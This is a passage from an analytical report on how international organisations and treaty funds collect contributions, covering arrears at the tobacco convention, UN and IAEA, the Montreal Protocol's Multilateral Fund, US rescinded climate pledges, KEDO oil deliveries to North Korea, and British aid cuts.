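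The WHO FCTC's *Payment of Assessed Contributions and measures to reduce Parties in arrears* (2025) shows how much of each period's dues remained unpaid on 30 April 2025.

| Period | Name of the dues | Due ($ million) | Still unpaid | Share unpaid | Share unpaid without Venezuela's debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | Voluntary assessed | 34.80 | $76,361 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2014–2015 | Voluntary assessed | 9.15 | $94,875 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
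| 2016–2017 | Changed in 2016 | 9.10 | $112,183 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 2018–2019 | Assessed | 8.80 | $121,006 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 2020–2021 | Assessed | 8.80 | $191,956 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 2022–2023 | Assessed | 8.80 | $446,256 | 5.1% | 4.1% |

The unpaid share is higher for recent periods, but governments had had only 16 months to pay for 2022–2023, compared with more than nine years for 2014–2015. The higher share is therefore not evidence that the new name made governments less willing to pay. A fair test would compare the unpaid share the same number of months after each period ended.

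The new name cannot have raised the final payment rate much either, because parties eventually paid 99% of the "voluntary" dues for 2014–2015. The change might have led some governments to pay sooner, but the table cannot show that. It does show that voluntary contributions can be very reliable when each payer has a stated share and the sums are small.

The dues for 2024–2025 show the difference between paying late and not paying at all. In April 2025, eight months before the period ended, 40% was unpaid. China owed almost half of that, and France and Japan together owed another quarter, but none of the three owed dues from earlier periods.

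On the same date, 71 parties were in arrears, which under the treaty's rules means owing at least two full years of dues. Of these, 27 owed less than $1,000. San Marino, a wealthy country, owed $228. Governments can usually afford such sums, so the cause of nonpayment is more likely to be neglect or the trouble of arranging a small foreign payment.

### Small budgets and concentrated debts

The ozone treaties' small trust funds pay for meetings and a secretariat. They are separate from the much larger Multilateral Fund, which had serious arrears in the 1990s. The trust fund for the Montreal Protocol expected $5.41 million in contributions for 2026, divided among the parties much as the UN budget is. On 30 April 2026, parties owed it $1.59 million from earlier years, according to UNEP's *Indicative financial report for the year 2026 as at 30 April 2026* (2026). By then, a third of the way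 through the year, they had paid 32% of their 2026 contributions.

Sixteen parties had older debts. The United States owed $700,518, Venezuela $306,853 and Iran $215,232, together 77% of the total. International sanctions have made it difficult for Iran to make foreign payments, so some of its debt may be involuntary.

These four bodies differ greatly in size, but their overdue debts are more alike as a share of a year's dues.

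| Budget and date | Dues for one year | Overdue debt | Debt as a share of a year's dues | Largest known debtor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, end of 2025 | about $3.7 billion | $1.57 billion | about 42% | United States, about 91% |
| IAEA regular budget, 2025 accounts | over €400 million | €124.2 million | nearly a third | – |
| Montreal Protocol trust fund, April 2026 | $5.4 million | $1.6 million | 29% | United States, 44% |
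| Tobacco convention, April 2025 | $4.4 million | $1.0 million | 24% | Venezuela, 40% |

A small budget evidently does not guarantee full payment, though four bodies are too few to measure the effect of size, and the tobacco debt built up over almost two decades. Venezuela owes money to the UN, the ozone trust fund and the tobacco convention, and the United States owes money to every body it funds in this comparison. Their debts depend more on conditions at home than on the rules of any one fund.

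Collection is less predictable when a few members owe large shares. If a country with a 22% share pays nothing, the body can collect at most 78% of its dues. The UN limits this loss by capping any one member's share at 22%. The United States, the largest debtor, never joined the tobacco convention, which probably explains part of the convention's good record.

Small bodies can have the advantage of cash reserves. The Montreal Protocol trust fund held $4.8 million in cash in April 2026, enough to cover more than nine months of its approved budget, so it could keep working despite unpaid contributions. Without reserves, even a minor delay in payment matters. UNIDROIT (2026), a small organisation that drafts common rules for private law, recorded a deficit of about €130,000 for 2025. Most of it came from a shortfall of about €100,000 in receipts, mainly late or unpaid dues, and two governments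 cited administrative or operational delays.

### How little a debtor loses

The usual penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a vote. According to the IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025), a member cannot vote if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years. The UN has much the same rule. The members can make an exception if the debtor could not have avoided the default.

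A government with dues of €10 million a year would therefore lose its vote when its arrears reached €20 million. If it owed €21 million, it would have to pay only a little over €1 million to vote again. The IAEA publishes the minimum each debtor must pay. A government that pays each new bill can stay just under two years behind indefinitely without losing its vote.

The rule compares a country's debt with its own dues, so a small contributor can lose its vote over a small sum while a large one keeps its vote despite owing far more. Venezuela has lost its vote in the UN General Assembly over a debt of tens of millions of dollars. In January 2026, the United States owed about $1.43 billion in past dues to the regular budget, which was less than two years of its dues (more than $1.5 billion). The UN's calculation also includes peacekeeping, for which the United States has large debts but is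 billed even more.

The former officials in The Korea Times think the two-year limit on arrears has so far been enough to deter prolonged default at the IAEA, which fits the evidence that most members eventually pay. But the limit doesn't make them pay in January instead of December, and the agency can run out of cash well before any member loses its vote.

Charging interest is a better response to late payment. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, charges 3% a year from April to June and 6% a year from July. A government that pays a bill of 1 million Swiss francs a full year late would owe about 37,500 francs in interest (3.75%). That is still fairly cheap, since many governments would pay a similar rate to borrow elsewhere. The ITU also has to collect the interest from the same members that have not paid their dues. By the end of 2025, it had calculated 2.3 million francs of interest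 on arrears.

The tobacco convention's secretariat has tried a softer approach, asking parties in arrears to pay or propose a payment plan by 31 March 2025. Some paid, but none submitted a plan. The treaty's governing committee then proposed to bar parties in arrears from serving on it or chairing working groups until they paid in full. The proposed ban might worry a government that wants one of those positions, but most countries do not hold one at any given time.

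A large contributor may withhold payment to gain influence. In August 2026 Grossi, then campaigning to become UN secretary-general, said he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to delay payments to an institution it wanted to change, but added that paying was an obligation. He noted that other major contributors were not offering to cover the American share. The UN could expel a member for persistently violating its charter, but expelling its largest contributor would make the shortage permanent.

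### Voluntary funds without shares

The Adaptation Fund, which pays for flood defences and similar projects in developing countries, has a yearly fundraising target but no formula that assigns each donor a share. It sought $300 million a year from 2023 to 2025, but donors pledged about $190 million (63% of the target) in 2023 and roughly $135 million (45%) in each of the next two years.

This is far below the IAEA fund's 95% or better, even though both funds are voluntary. Suggested shares probably explain part of the gap, but IAEA members also agree on their fund's target, whereas the Adaptation Fund's board chose a figure that no donor had agreed to meet. The Adaptation Fund also competes with several other climate funds for the same money.

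The Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects under several environmental treaties, combines voluntary pledges with firmer promises to pay. Donors choose how much to contribute in a replenishment every four years, and the ninth covers July 2026 to June 2030. Each donor then normally deposits a written commitment with the World Bank, which manages the money, and pays in instalments. After the commitment is deposited, the contribution is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense, but a government can make later instalments depend on approval by its legislature, as the United States usually does.

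Under an assessed budget, a government that wants to pay less has to persuade the other members to change the total or the scale, or fall into arrears. In a replenishment, it can pledge less the next time. The Facility could therefore collect every dollar of its pledges and still have much less to spend than in the previous four years.

### Paid in full, but too little

Large payers have long resisted increases in assessed budgets. According to the former officials, a group of mostly Western major contributors known as the Geneva Group began in the 1980s to insist on "zero real growth" in UN budgets, which allowed increases only to match inflation. The group later moved to "zero nominal growth", which allows no increases at all. With inflation at 2% a year, a frozen budget loses about 18% of its purchasing power in ten years.

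Parties to the tobacco convention have paid nearly all their dues, but the real value of those dues has fallen. The total has stayed at $8.8 million for every two-year period since 2018–2019, while US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024. Major contributors can fairly argue, however, that a body with guaranteed and growing income has less reason to drop work that no longer matters.

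When assessed budgets stop growing, donors often pay for extra work voluntarily. The political scientist Erin Graham, who has traced changes in the UN's funding rules since 1945, argues that this gives individual donors more control, because members decide together how to spend an assessed budget, while a donor that earmarks a voluntary contribution largely decides alone. Her evidence is mainly historical and concerns who controls the money more than how reliably it arrives.

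WHO's members have tried to reduce its reliance on voluntary contributions. By 2020 assessed dues made up less than a fifth of WHO's budget, and most of the rest was voluntary money for purposes the donors had chosen. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–2031, and they approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025. In January 2026 the United States left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

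## Why did the Montreal Protocol's fund do better than the others?

The ozone fund stands out because a clear result followed. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and nearly every developing country took part. The fund was not the best at collecting money, since its donors in the early years paid a smaller share of what they owed than IAEA members or influenza manufacturers have paid more recently.

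An explanation therefore has to cover both why rich countries kept paying and why poorer ones joined and gave up the chemicals. Some of the usual explanations cover only one of these.

### The London bargain of 1990

Developing countries were largely absent when governments negotiated the treaty in 1987. Robert Reinstein, a US negotiator, recalls in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that his side tried hard but failed to get South Korea to attend. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and acknowledged that they would need help. DeSombre (2000) writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this was not enough for most of them. When the parties renegotiated the treaty, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

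China and India were the main worry. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who described developing countries' tactics as "environmental blackmail", wrote that India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year and that China planned to supply refrigerators to 200 million households. DeSombre cites an estimate that the two countries would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. In 1989 both warned that they would not sign unless developed countries, which had caused most of the damage, paid much of their costs.

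At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in May 1990, the United States said it would oppose any requirement to provide additional aid, because the World Bank already had enough money. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990) traced this position to John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, and Richard Darman, the budget director. Cost can hardly have been the main objection, since the American share was about $20 million a year. DeSombre, drawing on a 1996 study of the fund that she wrote with Joanne Kauffman, attributes the resistance to fear that if rich countries paid for ozone, poorer ones would expect them to pay for other environmental problems too. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that even after the London meeting, American officials rejected European suggestions that the deal set a precedent for global warming.

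The United States held this position for about a month. Close allies, including the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, urged President Bush to reverse it, and in mid-June, after intensive lobbying, Sununu announced that the United States would support additional money. The costs and benefits of protecting the ozone layer had not changed in those few weeks, so diplomatic pressure probably caused the reversal.

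Countries then argued over control and technology. Developing countries wanted a greater voice in spending than the new American plan gave them. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with industrialised countries over access to the substitutes that Western companies were developing, until negotiators found wording that both sides could accept. According to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990), the fund was to have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Only $160 million of this was firm, and the rest depended on more countries joining, which in practice meant China and India. China had estimated its costs for the period at about $40 million. It announced during the conference that it would join, and Gandhi said a day later that she would urge her government to do the same. China joined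 in 1991 and India in 1992.

### Costs that were low and easy to estimate

The Montreal Protocol fund's small and predictable bill does not fully explain why donors paid it. Influenza manufacturers pay their small bill just as well, but the Adaptation Fund's donors fall far short of a target that is trivial for them.

The costs also did not look low when the treaty was negotiated. DuPont, the main American CFC producer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986. That year an American industry group concluded that fully satisfactory substitutes would not become available in the foreseeable future. DeSombre thinks companies believed this and were not hiding their research. But in 1988 AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics and food packaging.

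Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed them because the treaty would force customers to switch. Taxes then narrowed the price gap. The American tax on CFC-11 began at $1.37 per pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995. Regulation was therefore partly responsible for the low cost of the phase-out.

This explanation fits the fund better than the original treaty. By June 1990 donors could see that the bill would be modest, and China's estimate of its share was close to the one by Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP. That probably made it easier for the United States to give way.

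### What the donors gained themselves

The economist Scott Barrett gives the best-known version of the argument from self-interest in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained $1,363 billion for the same cost.

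On these figures, other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. Its $60 million contribution to the first budget would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of securing that participation by one in 37,000. This calculation overstates the fund's benefit, since most of the $2.2 trillion came from cuts that other rich countries would have made without a fund. The total also depends heavily on the value the agency put on lives saved far in the future. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the contribution would still look like good value.

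The Reagan administration had reached a similar conclusion before the 1987 treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes a declassified internal analysis which found that inaction would cost far more than banning the main ozone-destroying chemical. The analysis helped Reagan's officials overcome objections from his more conservative advisers.

Self-interest may also explain why Congress funded the American disarmament programme without any treaty obligation. It may partly explain why adaptation, which mainly helps the country that receives it, gets much less climate money than cutting emissions. But self-interest was not essential everywhere, since IAEA members gain little from a cancer clinic in Malawi and still come close to meeting their fund's target.

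It is also a poor explanation of why smaller donors contributed. New Zealand's contribution makes almost no difference to the ozone layer, so on a narrow calculation the country would do best to let others pay. Barrett recognises this problem. He argues that large gains made a strong treaty possible, but that the treaty still had to discourage countries from staying out and letting others do the work. He gives much of the credit for that to trade restrictions and payments to developing countries.

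DeSombre puts more weight on the institution, and calls the fund the element that "allowed for universal participation". The order of events supports her. Donors already stood to gain from Chinese and Indian participation in 1987, but neither country joined until after governments agreed to create the fund in 1990. The large gain gave donors a reason to pay, but they still needed an arrangement that the recipients would accept.

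### Companies with substitutes to sell

American CFC producers supported international limits because they expected strict rules at home and did not want to compete with unregulated foreign companies. Companies that had substitutes would also gain customers abroad. Reinstein describes the transatlantic talks as partly a trade negotiation. His colleague Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, suspected the European side of protecting ICI, a British chemical company that did not yet have substitutes.

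The fund also brought business to companies in developed countries. DeSombre notes that much of its money buys their equipment, chemicals and expertise. But commercial interest explains support for the limits better than support for the payments. If it were the main reason donors paid, the countries with the most advanced companies should have been the keenest on a fund. In 1990 the United States, home of DuPont, resisted it, while Britain, home of ICI, pressed for it. Commercial interest also made the London bargain harder, because companies that had invested millions of dollars in new technology were reluctant to share it.

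Other cases suggest that such sales help but do not guarantee delivery. American contractors earned money from dismantling Soviet missiles, which built support for the programme at home. Nuclear suppliers also had reactors to sell under Article IV, but feared what some buyers might do with the technology.

The commercial benefit to chemical companies may now be smaller. Zawya reports that some of the latest projects, in Brazil and Morocco, use ammonia for refrigeration. Ammonia is an old, widely made chemical that no company controls, although equipment makers in donor countries can still profit from the conversions.

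### Trade limits on countries that stayed out

The treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined it. Reinstein, who negotiated these provisions, also wanted to restrict goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and goods made with them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. The negotiators agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, but they agreed only to study whether restricting goods made with them was feasible.

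Reinstein uses refrigerators to explain the purpose of the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties. Early substitutes for CFCs were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so a manufacturer that kept using CFCs could undercut its competitors. Without trade limits, a country could profit by staying out of the treaty and taking over its competitors' markets. To comply with world trade rules, the treaty exempted any non-party that could show it was taking equivalent measures, which in practice applied only to Colombia. Reinstein says governments never had to impose the restrictions, because every country eventually joined.

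If trade limits were the main reason countries joined, those that relied on imports or exports should have joined without being paid. South Korea, whose exporters the negotiators had in mind when they drafted the limits, fits this prediction. It joined in 1992, agreed not to ask the fund for money, and gave up CFCs anyway. But it was also richer than most developing countries, so it could more easily afford to give them up without aid.

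China and India were exceptions. They could make the chemicals themselves, and DeSombre points out that they might have formed a trading bloc with other countries outside the treaty. Their joining largely removed that alternative, so paying these two large countries made the trade limits more effective against everyone else.

Trade limits probably reduced how much donors had to pay, though they cannot explain why donors paid. A country that would lose access to chemicals and markets by staying out of the treaty had less reason to demand more than its extra costs. Trade limits can also put pressure on members. In 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in HCFCs with other parties, according to *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026).

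The climate agreements have no such limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports, but suppliers weakened the incentive to join when they exempted India in 2008.

### Equal seats on the committee

Shared control should make recipients more willing to join. It might discourage donors, who have less say over their money, unless they too can block decisions. The ozone fund met both concerns by requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients. Russia ended American disarmament aid partly because it found the arrangement one-sided, which shows the risk of not sharing control.

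Whether donors pay seems to depend more on having a formula for their shares than on who sits on a fund's board. Developing countries hold half the seats on the Green Climate Fund's board and most of those on the Adaptation Fund's, yet neither fund has raised money as reliably as the IAEA's voluntary fund.

The ozone fund's staff may have mattered as much as its voting rule. At its third meeting, in 1991, the Executive Committee rejected every work programme the implementing agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. DeSombre writes that the agencies were shocked and began to coordinate. Over its first few meetings, the committee also let the fund's secretariat comment on proposals and send weak ones back. The committee was split evenly between donors and recipients, who could easily have traded favours by approving each other's preferred projects, but independent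 staff made that harder.

### Payment for verified results

Checking results did not attract more money to the fund, although donors should pay more readily when they can see results. The fund's country-wide agreements with checked limits date from the late 1990s. New contributions hardly rose afterwards, and by 2006–2008 they had fallen. This comparison is a rough test, and checking may have prevented a larger fall.

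The fund's committee made its money more effective by tightening the rules on what it would pay for. In 1996 China applied for funding to convert a plant that made halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and severely damage ozone, while it was building other plants that would increase its total output. The rules allowed this. The committee later required countries to show that their overall consumption was falling before they could receive money to close or convert a production plant. It also refused funding for plants built after August 1995, so that nobody could build a factory in order to be paid to close it.

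The exchange of Ukrainian warheads for reactor fuel worked similarly, with each delivery depending on the last. In both cases, officials could count what the recipient gave up. Payment by results would be harder to arrange for most climate adaptation, where success may mean that a future flood does less damage.

### Did the money cause the phase-out?

The Multilateral Fund reports that developing countries have eliminated 510,094 ODP tonnes of consumption and production since 1991. An ODP tonne is a tonne of chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. Adding consumption to production can count the same chemical twice, once at the factory that made it and once at the factory that used it.

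The fund also claims to have cut greenhouse gases for $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and estimates that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes of emissions from 1995 to 2021. Multiplying the two gives about $3.6 billion, close to all the money the fund has paid out. The fund therefore seems to credit itself with all of the avoided emissions, as if no developing country would have switched without it.

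A proper test would compare similar factories with and without funding. That is difficult because the fund supported nearly every eligible country, and those it did not support, such as South Korea and Singapore, were unusually rich.

The timing of the cuts is better evidence. Developing countries' first CFC limit took effect in July 1999. By early that year, according to DeSombre, the fund had approved nearly 3,000 projects to eliminate the use of more than 119,000 ODP tonnes, and about a third of that reduction had already happened. The treaty did not yet require those cuts, so the money probably persuaded many factories to convert early.

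National totals were less encouraging, because some large producers increased their use of the chemicals during the same years. They had little reason to use less, since they expected the fund to pay for the eventual phase-out, and higher use in 1995–1997 raised the level at which the treaty would freeze their CFC consumption. By 1999 China made 90% of the world's halons. That year Malaysia said it would delay its planned CFC phase-out until more funding was available. The fund and the treaty limits seem to have worked together, with the fund paying for conversions and the limits preventing new factories from offsetting them.

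The figures for 1999 also show how slowly the fund started. Eight years after donors began contributing, about two thirds of the reductions in approved projects had yet to happen. DeSombre and Kauffman had called the fund a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study. Scrutiny caused some of the delay, as when the committee sent back the agencies' first plans.

Some factories would surely have converted without help. Most rich countries phased out the chemicals faster than the treaty required. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied 61 countries that reduced CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits applied, and argued that the cuts looked largely voluntary. DeSombre replies to such arguments that companies were anticipating regulation and would not have changed so much without it. Neither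 argument shows what a foam factory in India would have done without the subsidy. But the subsidy must have become less necessary for exporters as substitutes became cheaper and foreign customers stopped buying goods made with CFCs.

The same doubt applies to current projects. UNIDO, which helps run the programme, says that companies in Brazil are paying to convert more of their product lines than the fund agreed to support. It presents this as a sign that the market is ready, but this could also mean that some companies would have converted the funded lines at their own expense.

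### The 2026 budget as a test

The 2026 decision in Kigali cut new contributions to the fund by 32%, even though the contribution formula, equal seats and verified instalments all remained in place. Those features evidently do not guarantee a steady income.

Donors may have cut their contributions in 2026 because they now gain something different from the fund. It spends much of its money on protecting the climate instead of the ozone layer, and the cost of replacing HFCs is less certain. However, donors had promised a record sum three years earlier, when HFCs were already part of the fund's work. The fund's unspent balance is a simpler explanation. If contributions recover once the fund has spent that balance, the cut will look like a correction. If they stay low while approved projects wait for money, that will be much stronger evidence that the earlier payments depended on the donors'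 interest in ozone.

### What another treaty could copy

Drafters can copy the contribution formula, the double majority, independent review of projects and payment in instalments. They can also copy the less familiar practices of making extra money available when important holdouts join and denying compensation to factories built after a cut-off date. The list of payable costs is harder to copy because the fund had to work out through experience what "agreed incremental costs" meant. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999) examines that process for lessons that the climate and biodiversity treaties could use.

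Trade limits are easy to write into a treaty, but they work only if the members control enough of the market and customs officers can identify the product. Even limits on CFCs were difficult to enforce, because new and recycled gas are hard to tell apart and developing countries could still legally make new CFCs. According to DeSombre, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among goods smuggled through some American ports in the 1990s.

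DeSombre considers the ozone case unusual because the United States expected such a large benefit from protecting the ozone layer, and because a few man-made chemicals with a limited number of uses caused the problem. Treaty drafters cannot create either condition. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the negotiations that produced the fund and the technology rules, but rejects the treaty as a general model.

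The availability of substitutes was partly the result of policy and partly luck. Governments did not have substitutes in 1987, but they created a market for them by announcing limits that companies found credible. Negotiators of another treaty could try the same approach, but they would take the same risk the ozone negotiators took, that chemists would fail to develop substitutes.

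## What happens when a donor government reverses course?

A government that pledges money for four years usually controls only the current year's budget. An American president can announce a contribution, but the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has appropriated. So a four-year pledge needs four budgets, and the country holds one presidential and two congressional elections in that time. KFF's *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments* therefore treats such pledges as commitments rather than transactions.

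Other donors have similar arrangements. Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact* notes that pledges to the Global Fund often need continuing approval from legislatures. In most of the fund's rounds, donors have paid between 82% and 93% of what they pledged.

When a donor pays less than it pledged, the fund can rarely make it pay the difference. The World Bank's *GCFF Trustee Report* (2026), on a fund that makes loans cheaper for countries hosting refugees, counts a pledge as a contribution only once there is a countersigned agreement. Even with an agreement, later payments may depend on a vote in the donor country, as they can at the Global Environment Facility.

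A promise can fail because the legislature won't fund it or because a new government doesn't want to keep it. The American pledge to the Green Climate Fund faced both problems.

### Six billion dollars promised, two billion paid

President Obama pledged $3 billion to the fund in November 2014, days after Republicans who opposed such spending won the Senate. Congress never approved money specifically for the fund during his presidency, so his administration paid from a general foreign aid account. It made its second payment three days before he left office.

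| Date | What the United States did | Paid so far ($ billion) | Promised but unpaid ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Obama pledged $3 billion | 0 | 3.0 |
| March 2016 | Paid $500 million | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| January 2017 | Paid $500 million | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| June 2017 | Trump stopped payments | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| April 2023 | Biden paid $1 billion | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Biden's administration pledged another $3 billion | 2.0 | 4.0 |
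| January 2025 | Trump rescinded all unpaid pledges | 2.0 | 0 |

In 2017 Trump stopped paying the pledge but did not cancel it. India-West's *Trump Cancels $4 Billion In Climate Pledges* reports that the pledge stayed on the fund's books, and Biden later paid half of what remained.

The second Trump administration ended that possibility. In a note dated 27 January 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the UN secretary-general that the United States "rescinds any outstanding pledges" (quoted in Mathiesen, 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing* (Mersie, 2025) reports that no donor had previously rescinded its outstanding pledges to the fund.

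The United States thus paid a third of the $6 billion it had promised, but the fund's current accounts do not show this shortfall. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists an American pledge of $2 billion in the first funding round, fully paid, and no American pledge in either later round. On these figures, donors have paid 99.9% of their first-round pledges, but the share would be 90% if the original American pledge of $3 billion were still listed. Anyone who calculates a delivery ratio from current accounts should therefore check what donors originally announced.

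Projects that the fund had already approved kept their funding. The Green Climate Fund (2026) said in January that its existing resources could cover all 336 of them, and that it had approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025. Countries that have yet to submit a project bear the loss of funding.

### Leaving a treaty and leaving its fund

The United States also withdrew from several climate and health bodies. A government can leave a fund in a day, but withdrawing from a treaty normally takes a year, so the announcement, the legal effect and the unpaid money should be considered separately.

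| Body | Announced | Legal effect | Money left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | The treaty sets no national amount |
| WHO | 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2026, by the American account | About $260 million in dues |
| Green Climate Fund | 8 January 2026 | Immediate | None on the books; $4 billion in pledges already rescinded |
| UN climate convention | 7 January 2026 | One year after the UN receives written notice | The treaty sets no national amount of climate finance |

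*US ditches world's biggest climate fund* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the United States announced its withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund a day after Trump moved to leave 66 international organisations, including the climate convention. Because of the notice period, the United States could not legally leave the convention before January 2027. It therefore still had finance duties under the convention throughout 2026, although it had left the main fund for carrying them out.

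The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States' Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) called the fund's goals contrary to affordable, reliable energy. The United States also gave up its seat on the fund's board, so it no longer has a direct say in how the fund spends the $2 billion the country had paid in. In March 2025, according to the American Society of International Law, the United States had already left the board of the much smaller loss and damage fund, which helps countries hit by climate disasters. It had pledged $17.5 million to that fund.

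The clearest case of unpaid dues is the United States' withdrawal from the WHO. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it had met its financial obligations for the current year. It later gave notice but left without paying what it owed. The usual penalty for arrears is the loss of voting rights, which does not affect a country that has already left.

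The same administration continued to fund some health work. It pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, according to fundsforNGOs' *Global Fund Raises Record $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6B from United States* (2026). This was 23% less than the previous American pledge of $6 billion, and Congress still has to provide the money.

### Did Washington keep paying the ozone fund?

It is unclear whether the United States paid the $38.5 million it owed the Montreal Protocol's fund for either 2025 or 2026. In mid-2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel $437 million already appropriated for international organisations and programmes. Schonhardt (2025) reported in *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* that the request included the treaty's money. Congress passed an amended package of cuts in July. This makes non-payment plausible but does not prove it, because the administration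 could have paid from another account or a later budget.

The fund's finances do not settle the question either. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (December 2025) complained that the fund was underspending and had "plenty of budget left". A fund with unspent money can go without a large contribution and still not cancel a project. The $335 million carried over into the 2027–2029 budget may also include unpaid contributions from donors. If the United States paid for neither year, its debt of $77 million would equal 23% of that carry-over.

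Support from American business is one reason the United States has stayed in the ozone treaty, where its negotiators still argued over the budget in 2026. Schonhardt quotes an industry representative who values the international work as a way to promote American technology and jobs. The US Chamber of Commerce had also lobbied for the Kigali Amendment. As in 1990, however, such support may not secure the annual payment.

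### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 offered North Korea energy in return for freezing its plutonium programme. North Korea would stop operating and building reactors that could supply material for bombs, and eventually dismantle them. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The target date for the first was 2003, and until it was ready North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, about 45% of its needs in 1996.

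The Clinton administration did not submit the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea to the Senate as a treaty. Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them thought the agreement rewarded bad behaviour. Congress refused to pay for the reactors promised to North Korea, so South Korea and Japan took on most of their cost. The Defense Department bought the first 50,000 tonnes of promised oil with emergency money. After that, an international consortium called KEDO bought the oil with whatever its members contributed.

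GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) records what arrived. After the first year, each year's oil was due by 21 October.

| Delivery year | Promised (tonnes) | Delivered (tonnes) | Last delivery | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,000 | 150,393 | October 1995 | 15.8 |
| 1996 | 500,000 | 500,000 | October 1996 | 67.4 |
| 1997 | 500,000 | 500,327 | January 1998 | 65.0 |
| 1998 | 500,000 | 499,910 | February 1999 | 48.7 |

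All the oil promised for these four years arrived, but the oil for 1997 and 1998 came three to four months late. GAO attributes the missed deadlines to uncertain funding. In some months KEDO delivered nothing, while in October 1996 it delivered more than a fifth of the annual total. By May 1997 it owed about $46 million to banks and oil suppliers.

North Korean officials demanded a schedule with dates. KEDO first provided one in February 1999, but warned that the timing depended on approval by the donor countries' legislatures.

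Late funding also made the oil harder to monitor. Jones (1999), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, told Congress that North Korea had stored large amounts because deliveries were irregular. KEDO had meters at the power plants but none at the storage tanks and pits, so it could not tell how much oil they held or whether any had been diverted. American officials thought perhaps 5% had gone to unauthorised uses.

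Because the promise was for a fixed tonnage of oil, the donors carried the risk of higher prices. Oil and freight cost less than $86 a tonne in February 1999 and $123 in August, which raised the cost of a full year's supply from about $43 million to $62 million. By January 2002 the annual cost had passed $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and officials still had to find the money each year. A fixed dollar amount would have been easier for Congress to budget, but North Korea would have received less oil when prices rose.

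The reactors were much further behind. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the plant was supposed to be nearly finished.

The agreement collapsed that winter. American officials who visited Pyongyang in October 2002 believed North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. According to the encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework*, North Korea said the American envoy, James Kelly, had made arrogant accusations without producing evidence. The United States then led KEDO to stop supplying oil. In late December North Korea moved to restart its reactor and expelled international inspectors. It cited the oil cutoff as justification, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). KEDO suspended work on the new reactors in 2003 and cancelled them in 2006.

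The late oil deliveries are a weak explanation for the collapse, since all of the oil came in the years GAO examined. North Korea had a better complaint about the reactors, which were the main benefit and years behind schedule. But delay does not explain why a government would pursue enrichment in secret instead of openly suspending its side of the deal. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. This made the American suspicions more credible, although it did not establish how far the programme had advanced by 2002. The United States and its partners did get an eight-year plutonium freeze for their money.

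### British and German cuts

Britain had more legal protection for its aid than most donors. A 2015 law required ministers to spend 0.7% of national income on aid each year. When the government cut this to 0.5% in 2021, after the pandemic damaged the public finances, it did not have to repeal the law. If ministers miss the target, they only have to explain why to Parliament. British aid fell from about £14.5 billion in 2020 to £11.4 billion in 2021.

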